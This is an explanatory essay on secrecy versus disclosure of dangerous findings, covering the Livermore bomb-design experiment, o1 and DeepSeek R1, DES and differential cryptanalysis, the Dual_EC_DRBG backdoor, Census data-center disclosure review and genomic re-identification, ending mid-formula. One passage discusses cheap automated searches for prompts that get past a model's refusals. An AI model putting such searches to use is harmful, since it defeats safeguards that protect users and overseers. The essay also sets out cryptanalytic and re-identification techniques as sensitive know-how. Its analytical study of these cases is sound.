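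People often cite the experiment to show that secrecy about bombs is futile. The designers credited two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: "knowing that a bomb could be built" and two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. That would take a comparison with an equally able team that had the same library but didn't know atomic bombs work, and after 1945 Livermore could not have found one. So the result supports the view that able physicists can work out a secret design from open literature, but it is weak evidence of what an announcement does alone.

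The experiment also supports the tacit-knowledge side more than its reputation suggests. It left out obtaining plutonium and manufacturing, where much of the practical skill lies. According to one appendix, a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, and running them would take several hundred staff and another $10 million a year. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought stolen blueprints would convey much less than people imagined.

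### OpenAI's reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It withheld the training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. On January 20, 2025, it released the full version, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming.

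Four months is fast, but the announcement only partly explains the speed. OpenAI had revealed its general approach as well as its success. It had also put the model on sale, so rivals could study its answers, and it later told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was also already close. In February 2024, seven months before the announcement, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.

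The effect of publishing the method is easier to see. After o1 appeared, outsiders guessed at several ways of building it, such as searching through a tree of possible steps or rewarding each step separately. DeepSeek reported in a paper that it had tried both without success, and that rewarding correct final answers was enough to produce long reasoning. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced this in a small model trained on a number puzzle, using about $30 of computing. The announcement of o1 probably helped most where a company already had the staff and computers to try several methods, while the paper let people with very little money try the one that worked.

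Before announcing a dangerous result, a developer could test more cleanly how much the news alone helps others. It could tell one trusted team that the result had been achieved, but not how, give a second team the same goal and resources without the news, and compare their progress. Livermore could not include an uninformed team, but a developer can while its result is still secret.

### When existence is most of the secret

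An announcement gives away most of a finding when rivals had thought the result unlikely, there are few methods to try, and each trial takes few resources. Fission met the last two conditions in January 1939, but the atomic bomb met neither, because even a country that knew a bomb was possible needed a reactor or an enrichment plant before it could test anything.

AI systems that generate and test ideas cheaply could make more findings meet these conditions. Suppose the earlier rival, who values success at 100 and puts feasibility at 10%, now has 50 equally likely methods, one of which works if the result is feasible. The rival tries them one at a time until one works or none are left. The table shows its expected gain, rounded to the nearest whole number.

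| Cost of each trial | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −941 | −410 |
| 1 | −38 | +75 |
| 0.1 | +5 | +97 |

When a trial costs 20, the rival doesn't search even after the announcement. When it costs 1, the rival searches only if the result is announced. When it costs 0.1, the rival would search anyway, so hiding the result only gives it less encouragement. As the cost of a trial falls, hiding the result's existence therefore becomes more useful at first, and then less.

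This applies mainly where a computer can check each attempt, as with a mathematical proof or a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. Early notices of software flaws raise the same problem. But someone would still have to make and test the toxic molecules that a program like MegaSyn proposes, so the bottom row of the table won't apply to chemical weapons until AI makes that work easier too.

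Many attackers may already expect that prompts can beat most refusals, so they would learn little from an announcement that two testers beat one. If the announcement adds that it took an afternoon, they also learn roughly how long a search will take. But outsiders need the same detail to judge how weak the safeguard was.

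## What did the secret behind the DES cipher protect, and what did it cost?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, was published in full in the *Federal Register*, but the reasons for its design were secret. Researchers who hold back part of a finding usually hold back the artifact instead. IBM, which designed DES, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on it, kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed a powerful way of breaking other ciphers. For about 14 years, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had strengthened DES or sabotaged it.

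### How DES works

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Don Coppersmith was on the team that designed the cipher. IBM later submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data.

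DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, about eight characters of text, with a 56-bit key that sender and receiver share. It splits the 64 bits into halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round it takes one half, expands it from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of the bits, mixes in 48 bits of the key, and looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes. Each S-box turns 6 bits into 4. DES then shuffles the resulting 32 bits, mixes them into the other half, and swaps the halves for the next round.

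The mixing uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XOR and shuffling are easy to undo, so the security of DES depends on the S-boxes. If each output bit of an S-box were just an XOR of some input bits, an attacker could find the key with simple algebra. The standard listed all 512 entries in the eight S-boxes but not IBM's reasons for choosing them.

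### Following a difference through the cipher

The attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret is now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in chosen bits, then predicts how the difference will change from round to round.

This works because the key cancels out. For example, the strings 010 and 011 differ only in the last bit. XORing both with the secret key 110 gives 100 and 101, which still differ only in the last bit. The attacker no longer knows either string, but still knows the difference between them.

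The S-boxes make the difference unpredictable, and some do this better than others. The table compares two invented S-boxes that each turn 3 bits into 3 bits, using the four pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit.

| Pair of inputs | Uneven box: outputs | Output difference | Flatter box: outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | 101, 110 | 011 | 000, 001 | 001 |
| 010, 011 | 000, 011 | 011 | 011, 100 | 111 |
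| 100, 101 | 111, 100 | 011 | 101, 110 | 011 |
| 110, 111 | 010, 111 | 101 | 111, 010 | 101 |

An attacker who guesses that the outputs will differ by 011 is right three times in four with the uneven box, but no guess is right more than one time in four with the flatter box. A full difference table gives these counts for every possible input difference.

The probabilities multiply as the difference passes through more boxes. If a prediction depends on eight uneven boxes, it holds about 10% of the time (0.75⁸), so an attacker needs around ten pairs of messages to see it hold once. With eight of the flatter boxes, it holds one time in 65,536 (0.25⁸).

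When the prediction holds, the attacker can learn part of the key. The attacker can read the input to the last round, before the key was mixed in, from the encrypted messages. The difference table lists the S-box inputs that could have produced the predicted output difference, and each of them implies a value for some key bits. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) work through an example with the first DES S-box. One pair of messages narrows six key bits from 64 possible values to eight. A second pair allows six values, only two of which are among those eight. Pairs for which the prediction failed yield more or less random values, so the attacker looks for the value that keeps recurring.

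### How IBM defended DES

IBM's team knew this technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith lists the rules they used to resist it. One rule limited how uneven the tables could be by requiring that, for any input difference, no output difference occur in more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs.

Other rules made it hard for a difference to vanish, which happens when an S-box gives the same output for two different inputs. If the whole difference vanishes in one round, the attacker can predict the next round with certainty. Under IBM's rules, a difference had to vanish in three boxes at once, which had a probability of at most 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The attack on full DES has to predict 13 rounds, and the difference must vanish in every second round, six times in all. This happens for about one pair in 160 trillion.

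After the attack became public, several researchers proposed S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables. Biham and Shamir showed that these would weaken DES, because a difference could then vanish in a single box one time in 16. The odds over the same 13 rounds would be about 1 in 17 million. The IBM team had instead kept the odds low for the particular differences that an attacker would want to use.

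### Suspicion and the Senate inquiry

Coppersmith explains that the decision to keep the rules secret followed discussions with the NSA. Publishing the rules would have revealed an attack that worked on many ciphers, which would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman of IBM as saying that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified.

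In 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie, Ralph Merkle and four colleagues tried to break DES. They worked out several of IBM's rules from the published tables and could see that somebody had chosen the numbers carefully, but not why. Many people suspected a *trap door*, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

The Bureau of Standards held a workshop on the mathematics of DES that September, and Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote it up. Participants concluded that the cipher was sound, but some objected that they couldn't assess it fully without all of IBM's design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. IBM's reply was probably true, but a company hiding a trap door could have given the same answer.

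Senate staff investigated in late 1977, interviewing people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere and studying more than 200 pages of documents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way", and that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the decisions. The study itself was classified, so the public received four pages of conclusions without the evidence. Later events support the finding on the S-boxes, but skeptics in 1978 could not check it.

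### Stronger tables and a shorter key

The committee also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES developed, had a 128-bit key. Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possibility, and the 56-bit DES key has about 72 quadrillion possible values.

Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost $20 million and could try every DES key in about a day. The Bureau of Standards answered that its existing computers would need 17,000 years. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought a special machine would take two to ten years to build and at least six months to search the keys.

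Anyone could join this argument without secret information, because the key length was public and the dispute was about the price and speed of chips. The critics were eventually proved right, although the committee's experts had vouched for DES for only five to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

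Whether the NSA strengthened or weakened DES therefore has no single answer, because the S-boxes resisted a secret attack but the short key left the cipher open to an obvious one. The agency may have wanted a cipher that only an organization with a budget like its own could break. Neither Coppersmith nor the committee confirms this, and the committee noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. But people who knew the key was short had some reason to suspect the S-boxes too, and IBM couldn't defend the S-boxes without revealing the attack.

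### The attack becomes public

Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a Japanese cipher. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES shortened to eight rounds, without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gave the first published attack that breaks all 16 rounds with less work than trying every key. The attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, or roughly 140 trillion messages that the attacker selects and the target machine encrypts. A machine that encrypted a million messages a second would take about four and a half years. Coppersmith considered this infeasible. He also thought it misleading to compare the 2⁴⁷ messages directly with trying 2⁵⁶ keys, because an attacker can try keys on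 their own computers.

The attack did more to dispel suspicion of the S-boxes than any official statement had, because researchers could now compare them with other tables. An earlier version of the attack needs 2⁵⁷ pairs of messages against DES, more than the number of keys. Biham and Shamir found that changing one entry in one S-box could cut this by a factor of about a million, to 2³⁷. If all eight S-boxes were random, about a million pairs would be enough in 97% of cases.

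### What the secret protected and what it cost

The secret protected the NSA's ability to use the attack on ciphers whose designers didn't know about it. The secret lasted surprisingly well, given that the S-boxes were public and outsiders had worked out several of the rules behind them by 1976. Even experts who were looking for something hidden found it hard to work out the attack from the cipher itself.

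The people harmed by the secrecy included anyone who relied on a vulnerable cipher. FEAL's designers had described it as better than DES in several respects, but Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with about 128 chosen plaintexts. Merkle, one of the Stanford critics of DES, later designed the cipher Khafre and a related function, Snefru, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. A personal computer could break 16-round Khafre in about an hour and the simplest version of Snefru in three minutes.

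These weaknesses harmed the public and may have benefited the NSA. Coppersmith doesn't say whether the agency ever used them to read anything, so outsiders can't judge whether the secret was worth keeping.

Secrecy may also have left DES weaker than it could have been. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published *linear cryptanalysis*, which looks for XORs of input and output bits that agree more often than chance. It breaks DES with about 2⁴³ (nine trillion) known plaintexts, which are easier to collect than chosen ones because the attacker only has to know the messages, not select them. IBM had a rule that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to an XOR of input bits, but Coppersmith didn't recall the team using a stronger rule that also covered combinations of output bits. Biham and Biryukov, in *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, later described another attack faster than trying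 every key, and suggested S-box rules that would have stopped it.

Outside experts might have noticed these gaps if IBM had published its rules in 1977. This is far from certain, because they had been studying the tables since at least 1976, and Matsui's attack did not appear until 1993.

The distrust is harder to measure. The Senate committee blamed vague regulations and the newness of public cryptology for uncertainty that discouraged scholarly work, but it did not blame the secrecy around DES. An NSA official even credited DES with stimulating cryptography outside government and ending the agency's monopoly, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). Publishing the cipher thus helped create the community that eventually discovered the secret. The same official recalled that the agency had not submitted its own cipher because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust".

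### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. The method relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone can multiply such a point by a number, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the point *s*Q, then uses *s*P to make its next secret number. If the person who chose the constants P and Q picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q, that person can recover *s*Q from the output by guessing the few missing bits, then multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, this gives them the generator's next secret number and all its later output.

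According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on Project Bullrun, a site run by cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out at a conference in 2007. Their attack needed only 32 bytes of output. Others had seen the problem earlier, and someone had raised it at a standards meeting, but they had not drawn public attention to it. Wong (2015), in *Juniper's backdoor*, adds that one variant in the 2006 version would have blocked the attack, but that a 2007 revision made it possible again.

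Shumow and Ferguson had shown that a back door was possible, but not that anyone knew *d*. Evidence of intent came after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) concludes from reports on the leaks that the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. This strongly supports the suspicion, though Project Bullrun does not try to settle whether the designers built in a back door.

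### What outsiders could have told apart

Outsiders can learn little about whether an algorithm's designers were honest from unexplained constants alone, since both DES and Dual_EC_DRBG had them. But by 2007 outsiders could have noticed two differences between the algorithms.

Critics of Dual_EC_DRBG could describe exactly how a trap door would work and prove it by choosing their own constants and predicting the output, but no critic of DES could do the same for its S-boxes. In 1976, the lack of such a demonstration was only weak evidence against a trap door in DES, because few people outside government knew much about breaking ciphers. The evidence became stronger as more researchers looked for a trap door and found none.

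The designers of Dual_EC_DRBG also had less excuse for silence than the designers of DES. Points chosen at random by a public procedure would have worked just as well, so they could have removed the suspicion with almost no effort. Bernstein and colleagues add that the generator was much slower than the alternatives and its numbers were less random, which made it an odd choice anyway. Random S-boxes, by contrast, would have made DES far weaker, but an outsider who insisted on them in 1976 as proof of good faith could not have known this without knowing the attack.

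IBM could have shown its S-box design rules to a few trusted academics, but this would have taught them differential cryptanalysis and left everyone else relying on their word. A cryptographic proof that the S-boxes followed secret rules would not have shown that the rules were good. Once Coppersmith published the rules, anyone could check them against the S-boxes, which had been public since the 1970s. He still would not tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known.

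## How do statistical research data centers let outsiders use confidential records?

A Federal Statistical Research Data Center is a secure facility where outside researchers analyze confidential US government records on individual people and businesses. Researchers who use tax or census records want to learn about groups, so the agency only has to hide what the records show about any one person or firm. This is an easier problem than IBM faced with DES, because it couldn't explain the design rules without revealing the attack they were meant to resist.

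The Census Bureau manages roughly 30 of these centers, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. The host provides the room and, according to America's DataHub (2023), reimburses the Bureau for the administrator who works there.

### Approval and the required benefit

An economist who wants to trace imports from the port to the businesses that finally use them needs records of individual shipments linked to records of individual firms. Published trade totals aren't enough. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) include a sample timeline for a similar five-year project.

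An outside researcher first sends a center's administrator a two- or three-page outline, and the two of them usually revise the proposal several times. She then applies through an online form that 16 federal statistical agencies and units share. She has to show that public data can't answer her question and that the project will benefit the Census Bureau.

By law, a project must benefit the Census Bureau. Title 13, which governs the Bureau's data, lets it swear in outsiders to assist with its own work. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* refers to thirteen acceptable kinds of benefit, and a project must provide at least one. In the sample timeline, the researchers write four papers for journals. They also give the Bureau a linked dataset and reports on faults in its trade data, such as overstated imports at some ports.

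An outsider with a good question but nothing to offer the Bureau therefore can't get in. Title 13 also rules out commercial and regulatory uses. Under the February 2026 guidelines, proposals should not make specific policy recommendations, projects may not bring in data that reveal anyone's party affiliation, and the Bureau may turn down proposals on sensitive topics or populations.

At least two subject experts read each proposal, and other staff check its policy implications, its privacy risks and whether the data exist. The Bureau allows up to 12 weeks for this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) reports that the shared application process takes 12 to 24 weeks, and longer if a state government or another outside body must agree. The import project might well need the tax authorities' agreement too, because business records often contain tax information.

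### Special Sworn Status

The economist can apply for *Special Sworn Status*, which lets her see the records, only after the Bureau has approved the project. She gives her fingerprints, lists where she has lived, worked and traveled, supplies references and sits for an interview. The Bureau makes the first check and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes the final one. The Census Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for this process. Including the project review, the total wait is six or seven months if the review takes the full 12 weeks, and about nine if it takes 24.

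She then swears to protect the data for the rest of her life. The status covers the confidential records needed for one approved project and is open to foreign nationals. The Bureau's website calls it a "security clearance", but it isn't a national-security clearance and gives no access to classified information.

The oath legally makes the outsider a kind of temporary staff member. On the application form, the Census Bureau's *Special Sworn Status* (2012), researchers offer the Bureau their services without pay. An economist who takes the oath still works for her university and chooses her own question, but she faces the same penalties as Bureau employees if she leaks a record. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists these as a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Congressional Research Service explains that Title 13 sets a maximum fine of $5,000,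 but higher fines in general federal criminal law may replace it.

The residence rule excludes many people who could otherwise check the work. A trade economist in London who doubts the American's results, for example, would have to move to the United States to examine the evidence. Every applicant, including US citizens, must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to a US-based institution. Nobody may work on a project from overseas, and the Bureau suspends the status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more.

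### Inside the room

The center stores no census or tax files. The economist works without internet or email on a computer that has no hard drive and connects to Census Bureau servers. She may not bring in a laptop or USB stick, or let in a cleaner or a colleague who forgot a badge, but the handbook allows a phone for playing downloaded music. The Bureau leaves names and Social Security numbers out of the files and, for many datasets, gives each person a code so researchers can link records.

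A researcher can analyze the data thoroughly because she can run her own models in standard software such as Stata, R or Python. Linking her own data on individuals costs more because Census Bureau staff must do the matching, for which they charged at least $25,000 per dataset in 2024. The center's access fee varies by location, and some agencies charge additional fees.

The rules are strictest about conversation. According to the Wisconsin RDC, one of the centers, even co-authors may discuss specific results only inside a center. The Census Bureau applies this restriction even to whether an estimate is positive or negative if it hasn't been cleared for release. It also warns that casually browsing confidential data is illegal, which discourages the exploration that sometimes reveals unexpected errors.

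The Bureau disguises some survey records before releasing them to the public, and a project may not hold both the disguised file and the original for the same year. Comparing the two could reveal how the Bureau disguised the records, but it would also be a particularly useful check on how much the disguise distorts a file that many other researchers rely on.

Some researchers can now work remotely, an option that was still a pilot in 2023. New researchers must start in the room. The Bureau doesn't allow remote work with tax information, so the import project would probably have to stay in the room.

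### What output review looks for

The economist may not take even a handwritten note out of the center. When she has results for a paper, she submits them with a memo and counts of the people or firms behind each number. The center's administrator checks the request, then a disclosure avoidance officer does, and the riskiest requests go to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. The handbook advises allowing at least six weeks. The reviewers check that the results protect confidentiality and fall within the approved topic. They don't check whether the economics is right, and her paper must include a disclaimer that the views are her own.

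In the simplest test, reviewers require a *minimum count* of people or households, or of firms and business locations, behind each statistic. If only one firm in a county imports steel, the county's steel imports are that firm's imports. If two firms do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

A minimum count isn't enough if one firm is much bigger than the rest. Suppose four firms import $60 million, $30 million, $6 million and $4 million of steel, for a total of $100 million. The second-largest firm can subtract its own $30 million from the total and conclude that the largest imports at most $70 million, which is within 17% of the actual figure.

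*Dominance rules* deal with this. Under the (n,k) rule, reviewers withhold a total if its *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* percent of it. If *n* is 2 and *k* is 85, they would withhold the steel total, because the top two firms account for 90% of it. Under the p-percent rule, reviewers withhold a total if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within *p* percent. The steel total would fail this rule if *p* were 20 but pass if *p* were 10. The Bureau keeps some of its thresholds secret, so a researcher may not be allowed to explain exactly why it withheld a number.

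A *differencing attack* reveals a confidential number by combining two numbers that are each safe alone. For example, the economist might publish total imports for all ten importers in a county, $480 million, and in another table the total for only the nine without a foreign parent, $310 million. Both totals might pass the minimum count and dominance rules, but anyone could subtract one from the other and learn that the foreign-owned firm imported $170 million.

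The handbook calls the leftover firm an "implicit sample", and researchers must supply counts for every implicit sample their results create. The Bureau also tracks how much output each project has released, so a researcher can't avoid closer review by splitting a large request into small ones. The work of checking output grows quickly, because 200 published totals make 19,900 pairs, and an attacker can also combine three or more totals.

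The risk of differencing makes results harder to check. A referee might ask whether a finding holds without the largest importer, but if the economist published a second total that left out that firm, anyone could subtract it from the first to get the firm's figure. Averages and statistical models carry the same risk, though less directly. The Bureau therefore urges researchers to settle their samples before their first request. For early results and robustness checks, it suggests releasing only whether each estimate is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. This information is released faster and is often enough, but it wouldn't show that an effect had shrunk by half.

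### Differential privacy and the ban on noise

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical way to limit what all these combinations can reveal. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The agency adds random noise to each statistic, and the definition sets how much any one person's record may affect what comes out. Call the noisy procedure *M*, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

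Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1, the factor is at most 2.72, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann's record is in the data can be at most 73% sure after seeing the output, whatever else they know about her.

The guarantee covers only what readers could learn from Ann's own record. If a study shows that smokers die younger, readers who know Ann smokes will learn something about her, but they would have learned it without her data too. The protection also weakens with each release. Two releases with ε = 1 each guarantee only ε = 2 together, so an agency has to set a limit on the total ε and stop releasing results when it reaches that limit.

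Counts of people need little noise, because one person changes a count by one. At ε = 1, the average error is about one. Totals for businesses are much harder to protect. If any firm might import up to $200 million, the standard method at ε = 1 adds an average error of $200 million, which would make the ten-firm total useless. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* describes a simpler kind of noise that the Bureau has used for decades in several of its business statistics. The Bureau multiplies the figures by random factors, which does not provide the mathematical guarantee.

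On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned both kinds of noise from new statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead use *coarsening*, such as rounding figures or merging small areas. They may use *suppression*, leaving numbers out, only as a last resort. The stated aim was to give the public accurate information, after complaints that noise had made the statistics less accurate and trustworthy.

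Coarsening makes statistics less accurate too. Rounding the two import totals to the nearest $100 million gives $500 million and $300 million. An attacker would learn only that the tenth firm imported between $100 million and $300 million, but honest readers would also lose most of the detail. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation in which only 10% of one set of workforce statistics could still be published without noise. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening would "reduce the level of detail drastically" in the data used to draw voting districts.

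The ban doesn't extend to outsiders' papers. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirmed that outside researchers at the data centers may still use other methods in their reports, with a disclaimer. This matters for research on small places, because the February handbook often calls for noise in estimates about areas with fewer people than the least populous state. An outsider might therefore publish county estimates that the Bureau could not publish as its own from the same records.

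If public tables become less detailed, more researchers will probably need the centers. Most of them would be worse off, because few people can wait seven months for access to a center, whereas anyone can download a table.

### The Five Safes and OpenSAFELY

Statisticians often describe an enclave using the *Five Safes*, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It divides the risk into five questions, and a strong answer to one can make up for a weaker answer to another. For example, the American centers give researchers very detailed data because they tightly control the people, the room and the output.

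The table applies the framework to the American centers and to OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying medical records.

| Safe | Question | US research data center | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The Bureau reviews purpose and benefit | The health service reviews the purpose |
| People | Will the users follow the rules? | Background check, training, lifelong oath | Training and a signed agreement |
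| Settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | Locked room or approved remote session | Code goes to the records, and users never open them |
| Data | What could the records reveal by themselves? | Much, even without names | Much, but users write code on dummy data |
| Outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Bureau staff check them | Trained checkers check them |

Researchers at Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19. The patient records stay with the companies that already store them for family doctors. A researcher writes the analysis code on their own computer, using invented records with the same layout as the real ones. The system then runs the code on the real records, and the researcher receives only summary results. Within months the team had published a study in *Nature* that used the records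 of more than 17 million adults in England to identify which patients were most likely to die of COVID-19.

OpenSAFELY makes analyses easier to reproduce than the American centers do. It publishes the researchers' code and a log of what has been run, so anyone can check the analysis for mistakes, and another approved user can rerun the code. Researchers also cannot look up a neighbor's diagnosis.

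But dummy data won't reproduce every fault in the real records. Suppose some clinics enter January 1, 1900 whenever they don't know a date of diagnosis. A researcher scrolling through the real records would quickly notice this, but one working from dummy data has to think of the problem first and write code to look for it. OpenSAFELY is therefore better suited to checking an analysis than to finding out what is wrong with data that seem suspect.

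### What outsiders can find and repeat

The American centers have let researchers find errors that no published table would have shown. In 2018, Kirk White of the Census Bureau and two academics, Jerome Reiter and Amil Petrin, examined the Bureau's records on factories. They found that for 79% of factories in the 2002 manufacturing census, the Bureau had estimated at least one missing value needed to calculate productivity. It had often used averages, which made factories look more alike than they were. Economists had been using these records to measure how much productivity varies between factories, and the averages distorted that measurement.

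The benefit requirement helps here, because finding faults in the Bureau's data counts as a benefit to the Bureau. But the public may learn little about such work. Every project must produce at least one technical report documenting its benefits, and these reports often contain confidential figures, so outsiders can read only the abstracts. Each project must also produce at least one public working paper.

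Approved researchers can reproduce a study's results, but the process is slow. The original researchers must leave their programs and a record of how they got from the original files to the final results, detailed enough for Bureau staff and other approved researchers to repeat the work. The files stay on the server for two years and then move to backup tape. A skeptic can also ask the authors for their code, which the Bureau can clear for release. To run it on the confidential records, though, the skeptic must have an approved project that promises a benefit, pass a background check and perhaps pay a fee. Few people will spend seven months and their own money checking someone else's results.

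The narrow scope of each project also limits researchers. If the economist notices while studying imports that the wage records look wrong, she must ask to expand the project, which the Bureau rarely permits and never more than twice, or submit a new proposal before she can investigate. The Bureau won't release results outside the approved topic, even if they reveal nothing about anyone. Projects typically last three to five years. Afterward, researchers may return at most twice, for up to a year each time, to answer journal referees.

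Only some of these limits protect confidentiality. Output review and the oath clearly do, and the residence rule probably helps, since American prosecutors can more easily reach someone who lives in the country. But the benefit requirement comes from the Bureau's legal authority to appoint helpers, and the limits on scope follow partly from it. An enclave for another kind of secret could keep the locked room and the output review without requiring reviewers to be useful to the institution that controls access.

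### Budgets and political control in 2025 and 2026

The agencies that supply the data are under financial pressure. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget line for several national household surveys from $113 million to $73 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for the Census Bureau*. For 2027, it proposed substantial cuts at most statistical agencies, the American Statistical Association reports. It also wants to move two agencies whose records researchers use at the centers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics. These are requests, and because the centers depend partly on fees and host institutions, any cuts may affect them mainly through smaller or later datasets.

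Control over the Census Bureau's privacy policy has already changed. The Disclosure Review Board supports a committee of senior bureau staff, and political appointees had not traditionally held permanent seats on it. Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee* reports that a new charter in late July made a political appointee co-chair, added other appointees, and dropped a requirement to reject political influence. One anonymous former employee predicted that the committee would block unwelcome topics or that career staff would censor themselves. The charter gives appointees more influence over the policies behind the rules for clearing a researcher's table, though it doesn't change the rules themselves.

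The Bureau also needs people to keep answering its surveys. Under the handbook, researchers should avoid even the appearance of a leak, because people who expect one may stop answering even if it never happens. The share of Americans who trust federal statistical agencies to keep their information confidential fell from 31% to 25%, according to Federal News Network's *‘Bedrock’ federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval* (2025).

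## How well has controlled access to human genomes worked?

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive of studies that link people's genes to their health. Approved researchers have traditionally downloaded copies of the data to their own institutions' computers, whereas users of a Census data center can't take out even a handwritten note. Genetic data is therefore much easier to check than census records but also much harder to protect.

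### How a committee decides

Anyone can read a dbGaP study's description, its questionnaires and a summary of what it measured. Access to individual participants' genotypes and health records is controlled. NIH's copies carry no names, but anyone who has another sample of a person's DNA could match it to that person's record.

Suppose a geneticist doubts a published link between a gene and diabetes and wants to rerun the analysis. To get the data, she describes her project, lists the people who will use the data, and has a university official sign the request. A *Data Access Committee* then decides whether to approve it. *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* (2025) explains that these committees check that the request fits the restrictions on the data, and that the researchers exist and have the means to do the project. The restrictions come largely from what participants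 agreed to. If they consented only to diabetes research, the committee can approve her request but not one from a colleague studying schizophrenia.

NIH runs the committees that decide who can use data in dbGaP. The main European archive instead requires each dataset to have its own committee, which may include the scientists who collected the data. Those scientists could refuse access to a critic, so NIH's arrangement is probably better for letting others check research.

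The geneticist doesn't have to offer NIH any benefit, and nobody at NIH reviews her results before she publishes them. But she and her university must sign a *Data Use Certification*, in which they promise to use the data only for the approved project, not to try to identify anyone, and to destroy their copies when the project closes. They also need NIH's written approval to share the data, or any "data derivative", with people outside the request.

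### Finding one person in a pool

Until 2008, dbGaP also openly published pooled results for hundreds of thousands of *SNPs*, single letters of DNA that vary between people. For each SNP, anyone could look up the *allele frequency*, the share of the participants' gene copies that had a particular letter. Geneticists assumed that an average across a thousand people concealed each of them.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. Their test asks whether a person's DNA is closer to the pool or to the general population. Let *Y* be Ann's own frequency at one SNP, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because she has two copies of each gene. Let *M* be the frequency in the pool and *P* the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. Then

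*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

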